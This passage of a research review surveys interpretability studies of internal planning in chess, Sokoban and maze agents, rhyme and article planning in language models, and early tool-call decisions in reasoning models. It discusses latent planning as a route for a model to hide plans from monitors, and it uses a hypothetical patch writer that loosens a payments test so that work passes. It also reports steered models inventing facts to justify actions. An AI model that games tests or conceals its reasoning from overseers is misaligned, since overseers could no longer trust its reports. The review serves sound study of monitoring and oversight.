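Look-ahead inside a network does not always determine what the network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the output stage of the same Leela network to its intermediate layers to see which move the network would have chosen if the computation had stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer produced the correct move but the final layer did not. Of the 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles they studied in detail, 45.6% ended in checkmate.

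The look-ahead seemed to be working in the forgotten puzzles. Patching gave results similar to those in solved puzzles, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. But most of the solutions required a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favoured safe play. When they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

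*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in a newer Leela network. White could checkmate in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The paper traces the higher probability of the capture to an overemphasis on defence.

A preference for safety that overrides a winning move is more likely a rule of thumb that usually helps the network win than a separate goal. The final layer often discards the sacrifice, but it also makes the network much stronger overall, with a rating of 2268 compared with 1670 for the layer before it. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's own value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose. Training would not have rewarded the mistake either, because the training search, when run on these puzzles, gave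 the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average.

The external search can also correct the error. With enough simulations, the full engine recovers forgotten puzzles, although it needs more simulations than if it took its move probabilities from the second-to-last layer. Similarly, an orchestrator that checks a worker's proposals may be able to overrule a biased worker, but it may take longer to find the better option if the worker's suggestions also determine what the orchestrator examines first.

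### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

The Leela network was trained on the results of a search, so it may have learned to look ahead by imitating that search. Networks that play Sokoban provide a test without this complication. In this puzzle game, an agent pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each is on a target. It cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve.

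The network in these studies, called a DRC, is recurrent, which means it carries activations over from one move to the next. It keeps a set of activations for each square, and in the main version three layers run three times before every move. It was trained by reinforcement learning, with no built-in simulator of the game and no search algorithm to copy.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. Bush and colleagues trained two probes on the agent's network. For each square, one read the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if ever, and the other read the direction from which the agent would next enter it. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually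 formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and in some examples the network replaced a blocked route with a longer one.

To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along the short route. They also added a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, with vectors from untrained probes for comparison.

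| Edited layer | Agent's route | Box's route | Agent's route, untrained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 56.2% | 33.7% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 72.7% | 29.8% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 80.6% | 27.8% | 4.1% |

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a DRC on hard levels from a standard collection. Their probe for box movements predicted at least 90% of them 50 steps in advance. Editing the plan changed the next box movement as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted an edit as successful if it worked for any of the three other directions without trapping the box. When they stopped editing partway through a bad plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

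Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, that the plan could be read without a probe. A channel is a grid of activations with one number for each square, and many channels, called path channels, directly record which way a box or the agent will move. Erasing what 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 non-path channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

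The 2025 study also explains much of how the network builds a route. Learned weights extend the route one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can develop. When two routes conflict, the stronger activations suppress the weaker ones. The researchers used this knowledge to strengthen the weights that extend routes. The network then solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

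Whether this amounts to search is less clear. Bush and colleagues think the process strongly resembles a search from both ends at once. The 2024 study counts a process as search only if it generates several plans, evaluates them and selects the best. It found no representation of each plan's value and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense. Routes compete within the network, which brings the two views closer, but a strong activation is not necessarily an estimate of how good a route is. The DRC clearly plans, but it may not be a mesa-optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective.

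### Extra computation before moving

If the network works out its plan gradually, more time should improve the plan. Researchers can give it more time by showing it the same board repeatedly without carrying out its moves. In the 2024 study, six of these steps at the start of a level raised the success rate by 4.7%, and the plans the probe read became longer and more accurate. In the levels that became solvable with the extra time, the agent had previously been pushing the first box onto a target about four steps too early. Bush and colleagues found that the ability to benefit from extra time appeared alongside the readable plans during training.

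The agent also learned to gain time for planning by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level, and giving the agent six extra steps of computation eliminated about 75% of these early circles. The plan's accuracy rose by 0.96 percentage points per step while the agent was circling, compared with 0.60 at similar times in other games. When Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the network with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty, it replaced many of the circles with standing still.

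The network thus learned to delay irreversible actions while its plan is still poor, a rule that engineers might otherwise have written into a runtime. Someone who read only the code around the DRC would not find this rule.

### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

Editing a plan is different from editing a goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* also examined the internals of its network, which went to the cheese in some mazes and toward the top-right corner in others.

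The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network track the cheese's location. They replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze and looked at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The network's most likely move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

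The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting one of the 32,768 activations at that stage to a high value. The agent then often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation. This did not work everywhere, and it worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. The average probability of each step along the direct path to the chosen square was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

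This only weakly supports the idea that a goal is located in one place. The edited activation seems to represent the cheese's location, and a false belief about that location can redirect an agent without changing its goal. Similarly, telling a patch writer that the failing test is in a different file would change which file it opens, but not whether it prefers honest repairs. The researchers also made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Removing this vector made the agent less likely to seek the cheese, but often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network.

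The agent's tendency to go to the top-right corner also did not depend only on those 11 channels. Adding a vector for that corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to. The researchers describe the network's goal representations as redundant and distributed. Editing these representations gives people some control over the agent, but finding the 11 channels would not reveal everything that determines where it goes.

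### Planning and the choice of ends

The chess and Sokoban results weaken any version of the localization claim that assumes planning happens only in the component designed for it. Leela's network learned to look ahead even though its developers had written a separate search algorithm, and the DRC learned to plan without one. Assigning planning to an orchestrator therefore does not guarantee that a trained worker won't also plan.

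But these results do not show that either network has a goal of its own other than winning or solving the puzzle. In the chess experiments, the researchers chose positions where the best move was also the winning one. In Sokoban, the plans moved boxes to targets, which is what training rewarded. As in the CoinRun experiments, neither network received instructions that could change its aim. The maze network did learn to pursue something other than the cheese, but the evidence there concerns how it represents locations, and the study did not test whether it plans a route. So the evidence for planning and the evidence for a wrong goal come from different networks, although nothing in these studies suggests that one network could not have both.

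AlphaZero also shows that finding the search may not be enough to find the goal. The search code chooses moves that lead to high values, but for most positions the network supplies those values. If training had taught the network to overvalue keeping its queen, the search would favor moves that keep the queen, and would sometimes miss a win as a result. An engineer who read only the search code would learn that it looks for high values, but not which positions receive them, because that depends mostly on the network's weights.

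## Where planning happens inside a language model

AlphaZero's developers wrote its search as separate code, but a language model has no such code. It produces text one token at a time, and its basic training rewards it only for predicting the next token. In principle, it could write a sentence without planning its ending. If it does plan, the plan must be either in the text it has already written, where anyone can read it, or in its activations.

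To locate a plan in the activations, researchers have to find both its position in the text and its layer. Attention heads carry information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a plan for the end of a line must be stored at some earlier token. It can affect the words in between only if attention heads carry it forward to them.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Rhyming verse is a convenient test of planning because only the last word of a line has to rhyme. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that it had candidate rhymes ready before it wrote the first word of the second line. They had expected it to write most of the line freely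 and look for a rhyme only at the last word.

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers first trained a transcoder, a second network that imitates part of the model using units that are easier to interpret. Only a few of these units, called features, are active at any time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a particular word or sound. The researchers then traced which features had contributed to the final word, "rabbit". An important contribution came from the line break after the first line, where features for the sound of "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

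A transcoder only approximates the model, so this trail was a hypothesis, which the researchers tested by changing the original model's activations. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. When they also added a feature for "green" from a different poem, the model became likely to end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. The same edit had no effect at any other token they tried.

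The planned word also affected the words before it. The researchers traced the word "like" back to the same "rabbit" features, which had activated features for making comparisons. A comparison is a natural way to bring a rabbit into a line about hunger. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model dropped the comparison and wrote about "a powerful habit".

The researchers then added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. For example, a poem about moonlight that had ended in "night" now ended with a green meadow. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they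 try, and that their published examples are successes. The results are good evidence that this model can plan a rhyme, but they don't show how often it does.

### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, based a definition on these results. They call planning latent if the model does not write the plan out, and they require an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

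- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to produce a context in which that word or concept fits.

Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may already represent Austin when it processes "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from naming Austin. That would be forward planning. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation probably doesn't affect how the model leads up to "Austin".

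Choosing between "a" and "an" is a simple case in which a model must prepare for a later word. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an accountant". It can choose "an" reliably only if the coming noun already affects its choice. Hanna and Ameisen had the language model Claude 4 Sonnet write descriptions of professions and objects, then checked them by hand. The final set had 458 descriptions, of which 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an". The researchers used them to test Qwen-3, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. The table shows how the results changed with the number of parameters.

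| Parameters | When the noun needs "an" | Features for the coming noun |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Always writes "a" | Seldom active |
| 4 and 8 billion | Improves with size but is unreliable | Far fewer active when the model fails |
| 14 billion | Writes "an" more than 80% of the time | Many active, whether it succeeds or fails |

In the largest of these models, features related to accounting were active at the word "is". They activated other features that made the model more likely to write "an". To check that the models used the features for the coming noun, the researchers set them to zero where a model had succeeded and multiplied them by five where it had failed. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", probably because "a" is more common and a model can write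 it by default.

The "accountant" features must raise the probability of "an" mostly through intermediate features that determine the article, rather than directly because the two words often occur together. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the "accountant" features while holding all the others fixed, the effect on "an" was much weaker.

Lack of knowledge does not fully explain the smaller models' failures. In another task, a model had to complete a sentence about five dogs, four of which had left. Small models could work out that one dog remained, but they did not use this to choose the verb and wrote "there are 1 dog". Spanish articles were harder for models of every size. Even the best model chose "la" correctly no more than about 60% of the time, and the researchers found few features for the upcoming noun.

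### Disagreement over couplets

Choosing an article requires planning only one word ahead. To test whether Qwen-3 plans over a whole line, Hanna and Ameisen had it complete 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it began most lines with little planning. Near the end of a line, features that indicate an approaching line ending became active. They directed attention heads to the end of the first line, and these heads retrieved the rhyme's sound before the model produced the last word.

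At the end of the first line, the researchers then weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets, which is evidence of forward planning. The words in the middle of the second line also changed, but this did not show that they prepared for the new rhyme.

To test whether the edited line had prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the edited one, then asked the model to finish each while they continued to push it toward that rhyme. If the edited line had prepared for the rhyme, the model should have produced it more often with that line, but it did about equally well with both. In a small minority of couplets, the researchers found features that seemed to prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night", but not a whole line.

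Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model at the end of the first line, away from one rhyme and toward another. Before steering, for example, one of Google's Gemma models followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered toward words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The whole phrase after "above" changed to suit the new ending.

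Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words in a line prepare for its rhyme by showing a model only the second line, without its last word, and having it supply an ending. Even with no first line to suggest a rhyme, all 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written while a model was steered toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. In a separate test with questions, steering models toward a different answer also changed whether they wrote "a" or "an" before it.

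The two tests measure different things. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model toward the new rhyme while it finished the line, which could have hidden a small contribution from the earlier words. Maar and colleagues removed that influence, so their test is better at detecting it. But they removed only the last word, and "Bathed in a golden" leads naturally to "light" even if the model settled on "light" only a few words earlier. Their result therefore shows some backward planning, but not that small models usually compose a whole line toward its rhyme.

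### Information a model does not use

Some earlier researchers relied on probes alone, and treated information about later text in a model's activations as evidence of a plan. Hanna and Ameisen give the counterexample of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the 6 from the model's activations at the 0, because the same numbers always follow. But the model could produce the sequence by adding two at every step, without preparing for the 6. Similarly, a probe might predict the last line of a patch only because the patch writer ends every patch the same way.

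They found a similar gap in a more natural task, where models read the first sentence of a story and added a sentence that introduced an animal. In some models, a probe on the last token of the prompt could often predict the animal. For Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the model had stored its choice there and relied on it, the other animal should have appeared, but it did so less than 10% of the time in every model they tested.

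The probe had probably detected something correlated with the eventual animal, such as the story's setting. The model could still use the rest of the prompt when it chose the animal. The sentences also showed little preparation for a particular animal. One described a "small, curious fox", but many other animals could be small and curious. This experiment does not rule out a plan spread over several tokens, because the researchers replaced activations at only one token.

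### From the rhyme word to the line break

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) applied the same distinction to the location of rhyme information. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on another 200. Each probe had to predict the word the model would later use as its rhyme from the activations at a single token.

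In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break predicted the rhyme much better than probes at the first word of the new line. If information about the rhyme had simply accumulated with each token, probes at the later position should have done at least as well. The line break's advantage also grew with model size, from 0.11 to 0.38 in the Gemma family. In ordinary prose, probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess based on word frequency, although the rhyming words were about that far from the line break. The end of a line of verse evidently has a special role in these models.

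A line break could contain this information only because the model had just read the rhyme word. Ma and Rui therefore used activation patching. They wrote pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activations at one token from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear". The table shows the results for four of the models when they replaced the activations at every layer.

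| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. The others continued to rely on the rhyme word itself, even when a probe could easily read the rhyme from the line break. Engineers monitoring the line break in Llama-3.1-70B could often predict the rhyme, but they could not change it there.

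Ma and Rui also patched Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time and found that the location influencing the rhyme changes partway through the network. In the early layers, changing the activations at the rhyme word changed the rhyme, while changing those at the line break had no effect. Around layer 30 of 62, the influence shifted from the rhyme word to the line break. Patching the line break had its largest effect at layer 33, where 63% of new lines followed the substituted rhyme.

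Attention heads appear to move the information from the rhyme word to the line break. The researchers ranked heads in the relevant layers by how strongly they attended from the line break to the rhyme word. Replacing any one head's output had no measurable effect, and replacing the top three together had almost none. Replacing the top five made 46% of lines follow the new rhyme. When the researchers changed only the part of these heads' output that depended on the rhyme word, the figure rose to 57%, about 90% of the effect of replacing all the activations at the best layer. Replacing the output of random sets of heads had no effect.

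These percentages come from only five pairs of first lines, with 20 completions for each pair. At layer 33, the rate ranged from 40% for one pair to 90% for another, and the 95% confidence interval for the average was 48% to 78%. The share that passes through the five heads is even less certain. The broad difference between models is better supported than the exact figures, because Ma and Rui found it again when they repeated the main comparison with steering and ten kinds of rhyme. Of the three large models they compared, only Gemma-3-27B used the line break.

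Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma-3-27B and in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads read the rhyme information from the end of the first line while the model wrote the second. In four couplets, patching only these heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect. The heads mattered mostly near the end of the second line, which fits Hanna and Ameisen's finding that much of the computation for a rhyme happens late.

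Gemma2 9B uses the line break and the larger Llama-3.1-70B does not, so size alone doesn't explain which models use it. Gemma models treat a comma and a line break as separate tokens, while the other two families combine them, but this can't be the whole explanation because smaller Gemma-3 models don't use the line break. Engineers would have to locate the plan separately in each model, and perhaps for each task. When Maar and colleagues studied questions instead of rhymes in Gemma2 9B, the heads that carried the rhyme contributed little, and a different head seemed to be important.

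### Planning and improvising in code

The same model can also plan in one task and improvise in another. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-2B the line about the carrot. It replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes as well as Haiku's line does. But the features for "habit" affected its output only when it reached the last word. Features for sounds and for compulsion (suggested by "had to grab") apparently combined at that point to select the word.

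Nainani and colleagues counted a feature as part of a plan only if it pointed toward a particular later token (the planned token). Suppressing the feature early also had to change the next token, change at least one token between that one and the planned token, and remove the planned token from the output. They excluded cases where the planned token was already in the prompt or where suppression produced nonsense.

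They applied this test to 60 short programming tasks that the model had solved. They could classify 24, finding planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. One task was to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. In the programming language Python, which counts from zero, the sorting instruction ends with the number 1. The model was already representing that 1 when it wrote a comma much earlier in the line. When they suppressed the feature representing the 1, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests.

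A patch writer might plan in a similar way when it loosens the test in the payments example. It could begin the comparison with `abs(`, which computes the size of a difference, because it is already preparing to allow a difference of one cent. The orchestrator's instructions would contain neither `abs(` nor the one-cent allowance. If engineers knew where the model represented the allowance, they might detect the change a few tokens before it appeared. But they would still need to know whether the patch writer was trying to make the tests pass or believed the test was too strict.

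A plan can also be wrong. Nainani and colleagues compared the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B with its base version, which has not been trained to follow instructions. The base version solved all 11 tasks on which the tuned model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned model had planned. In one of the failures, the base version was preparing for two different formulas at once. When the researchers suppressed a feature for the wrong formula, it wrote the correct one. Instruction tuning had apparently helped the model choose between plans, but it had not created the ability to plan.

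### How far ahead information reaches

A model's planning horizon is how far ahead of its present output it prepares. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, studied it in small models that they trained on artificial tasks. They compressed the activations from the prompt into a short code A, and the activations behind a later token into a code B. They then computed the mutual information between the two, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

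I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the probability that codes a and b occur together, p(a) and p(b) are their separate probabilities, and the sum covers all pairs. If the codes are independent, the result is 0.

In a task based on artificial grammar, the prompt contained much information about the next token, but only about a fifth as much about the token ten positions later. When models instead had to find a route through a network of numbered points, the prompt's activations on short routes contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backward from the destination. This would make sense, because a point that looks promising at the start may lead nowhere.

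Each network had two correct routes and one decoy. When a model gave one correct route, its activations also contained information about the other. On short routes, the activations shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct route as with the decoy. On longer routes, where the model was less accurate, the ratio was only 1.45. This suggests that the model represents more than one solution before selecting one, much as Haiku had both "rabbit" and "habit" available.

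Mutual information has the same weakness as a probe. Suppose a model counts up in even numbers after half of its prompts and in odd numbers after the rest. If A is the kind of prompt and B is the model's tenth number, then A determines B. Their mutual information is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, the maximum for two equally likely sequences, even though the model only has to add two each time. The results on routes are therefore evidence about what information the activations contain, but they only suggest how the model uses it.

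In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) looked for information about whole paragraphs in the activations of Llama-3.2-3B. They took the activations at the break before a new paragraph, inserted them into a copy of the model with an otherwise empty prompt, and let the copy write. They also trained a simpler decoder to turn the activations into text. They scored each result by its similarity to the paragraph the original model wrote after the break.

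| Source of the text | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Copy with the inserted activations | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Trained decoder | 0.55 |
| Full original context | 0.82 |

The paragraph break thus contained about as much information as the next five tokens would have. This was often enough to identify the subject but not the details. When the researchers tried to recover an outline of a whole document from the start of the response, they did much worse on details. Either the model had not planned that far ahead, or their decoder could not extract the plan.

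In experiments with prompts that asked for paragraphs on two unrelated topics, information about the second topic was strongest between 60% and 80% of the way through the layers and was concentrated at the paragraph break. In Gemma-2-9B, text generated from activations just before the break had an average similarity of only 0.12 to the second paragraph. At the break, the average rose to 0.48. The model seems to have turned to the second topic only when it reached the break, although the prompt had specified both topics.

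The copy could use the inserted activations when it had nothing else to guide it. The original model also had the prompt, so it may not have relied on the information at the break. Pochinkov and colleagues don't determine whether it did. Their results show that a monitor could sometimes predict a paragraph's subject before the model writes it, but they don't show that changing the same activations would change the subject.

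### A planned word and a lasting aim

The plans that researchers have confirmed by changing activations in these language models are short, such as the next grammatical article, a rhyme or a later part of a line of code. They also depend on the task. Haiku planned "rabbit" because the previous line ended with "grab it", and a different ending would have called for a different rhyme. In the terms used for the patch writer, the planned word is a subgoal that serves a given goal. None of these experiments tested whether a model had an aim that persisted when its instructions changed.

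Hanna and Ameisen consider latent planning relevant to scheming because a model that can plan without writing anything down could hide its plans from people who read its output. They found little complex planning in Qwen-3, but they expect the ability to matter more as models improve. The models in these studies are much weaker than the strongest current ones, so their limited planning horizons are poor evidence of what a newer model can do.

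How a model is trained may affect its planning as much as its size does. During basic training, a model always continues from real text. If it would have written "a" before "accountant", it still continues from the "an" in the text, so its mistake doesn't affect what follows. In reinforcement learning, it continues from its own output, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this puts more pressure on a model to plan. Developers now train many agents this way, on long sequences of tool calls, so a worker may be under more pressure to plan internally than the models in the couplet experiments were.

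A lasting aim would also be harder to locate than a rhyme. Researchers could start with the word "rabbit" and trace its causes back to the line break, but a hidden goal may never produce a single word that reveals it. Hanna and Ameisen propose starting instead from a broader action, such as a refusal or a suggestion, and finding a direction in the activations that corresponds to it. For the patch writer, that action might be editing a test. Engineers could trace its causes in many tasks and check whether the same cause recurred when the orchestrator's instructions changed.

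## Decisions made inside components that call tools

An orchestrator that hands over a task usually leaves the worker to decide whether to call a tool, which one to call, and what to enter in it. A language model's plan for a rhyme affects only the text, but a worker's tool calls can also change files, send messages and spend money. This conflicts with the third premise of the localization claim, that workers make no consequential choices beyond those passed down to them.

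Many workers are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they act. If a worker makes its choice in that reasoning, people or other components can read the choice there. But if the choice is already present in the activations before the worker starts writing, the written reasoning may only be a justification for it.

### Tool calls that a probe can predict

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studies how early this choice appears in two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. It uses two sets of test cases, When2Call and BFCL. In When2Call, a model receives a request and a list of tools, and it should call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information, or say that it can't help. The BFCL cases are simpler, because either one of the tools suits the request or none does. The researchers recorded activations just before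 the first word of reasoning and at several later points, and at each point they trained a probe to predict whether the model would end up calling a tool.

The probes were evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random case where the model called a tool than to one where it did not. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Before either model had written any reasoning, AUROC was above 0.90 for all four pairs of model and test set, and above 0.95 for three of them. It dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The earliest prediction agreed with the last one more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning could have changed some choices but not most of them.

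A probe could also score well without detecting a decision. In the BFCL cases, the right action depends on whether any of the tools suits the request. A probe that detected a mismatch between the tools and the request could predict the model's behaviour well, even if the model had not yet made a decision.

### Pushing a model toward a call

Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore also steered the models, using a vector computed from cases with and without a tool call. They added the vector to encourage a call and subtracted it to discourage one. The table shows how often the strongest steering changed the model's choice, with 100 new cases for each entry.

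| Model and test set | Stopped calling a tool | Started calling a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The rates ranged from 11% to 79%. A vector of similar size from the unrelated task of separating true statements from false ones changed none of the choices, so general disruption is a poor explanation for the changes.

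In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool adjusted the volume. Without steering, the model reasoned that it had no way to play music and told the user so. With steering, it again noted in its reasoning that the tool only adjusted the volume, but it concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100, and did so.

The steered model's written reasoning often justified the new choice. Two other language models compared the steered responses with the originals. In 53 of the 58 When2Call cases where steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool and the two judges agreed, the response relied on facts, default values or user wishes that the model had invented. Steering away from a call could produce reasoning that looked conscientious. When asked for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, the model normally ran the search. Under steering, its reasoning treated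 the missing state as a problem, and it asked for more details. An orchestrator that received this question would probably treat it as ordinary caution.

Steering shows that this direction in the activations influences tool calls, but not that an unsteered model has already chosen before it starts to reason. The researchers computed the vector from activations before the reasoning but applied it throughout the response, so it could also have acted on the reasoning or on the final choice. Qwen3-4B was harder to steer with its reasoning switched off. On When2Call, the strongest steering then triggered a tool call in only 29% of cases, compared with 62% with reasoning on, perhaps because a shorter response gave the vector fewer chances to take effect.

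### Easy answers and hard ones

Whether a model commits to an answer early seems to depend on how much it needs its reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no questions. The models can reason in writing when asked but had no special training to do so. On questions about whether an action was socially acceptable, reasoning made little difference to accuracy, and probes predicted the answer beforehand with a score above 0.99. On logic puzzles, where reasoning raised one model's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%, the probes scored between 0.69 and 0.88.

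An early answer was not necessarily final. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with three dots, the models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake implying the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers to questions about anachronisms. The models didn't need the reasoning to reach those answers, but they often followed reasoning that contradicted them. A worker that commits early might therefore still respond to a correction from its orchestrator.

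Steering changed the answers more often than equally large pushes in random directions, although here too the steering continued through the final answer. Some of the steered models made up facts to support their answers. One called the footballer Lionel Messi a basketball player. Others reasoned correctly and then gave an answer that did not follow. One stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then concluded that "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible. A monitor that checked only whether each statement in the reasoning was true would miss this second kind of error.

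Cox and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Early probes were much weaker on every task except the anachronism task, and steering had a negligible effect even on that task. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models decide more of their answers during their written reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered two reasoning models toward or away from tool calls, so the results may differ because of the models or because of the kind of choice being steered.

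### Decisions that form during reasoning

A choice about whether to act doesn't always appear early. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) gave Qwen3-8B transcripts of group conversations and had it decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. It should speak, for example, if the group has accepted a wrong deadline. Only about 13% of the points called for speaking, so a probe that always predicted silence would be about 87% accurate but have an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC is therefore more informative than accuracy here.

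Before the reasoning, a probe on the model's activations scored 0.664, and a classifier that saw only the text of the conversation scored 0.631. The activations therefore revealed very little that the text did not, which suggests that the model had not yet decided. After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976. The BFCL results need the same comparison with a text-only classifier, because it separates a choice inside the model from clues in the prompt.

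Mendi and Bent then trained a version of the same model to output its decision without any reasoning. A probe could now read the decision at the end of the prompt with a score of 0.997, compared with 0.621 from the text alone. The new version also did the job better, missing 7.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, compared with 57.9% for the original model with reasoning. It spoke out of turn slightly more often, in 27.6% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, up from 23.2%. Developers who reward only correct decisions may get a model that performs better but leaves no written record of how it decides.

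To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, the researchers cut it short, which changed many decisions. But replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, because disrupting the usual format pushed the model toward speaking nearly every time. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved the decisions back toward the original ones, a modest but statistically reliable effect. The reasoning therefore contributes to the decision, though less than it appeared from the first comparison.

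Written reasoning can have a much larger effect when developers train a model to act on it. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that drive cars or control robots from camera images. When they replaced a driving model's reasoning with incorrect reasoning without changing the image, its navigation score fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. But models trained to choose the action first and explain it afterwards performed better. Like Mendi and Bent's results, this gives developers a reason to prefer workers that choose before writing any readable reasoning.

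### The next word and the final choice

Even an accurate probe may detect something other than a decision. A model considering several options names them as it reasons, and just before it names one, its activations must contain the information needed to produce that name. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated this information from the final choice by training two probes on the same activations, one to predict the option the model would name next and the other to predict its eventual answer.

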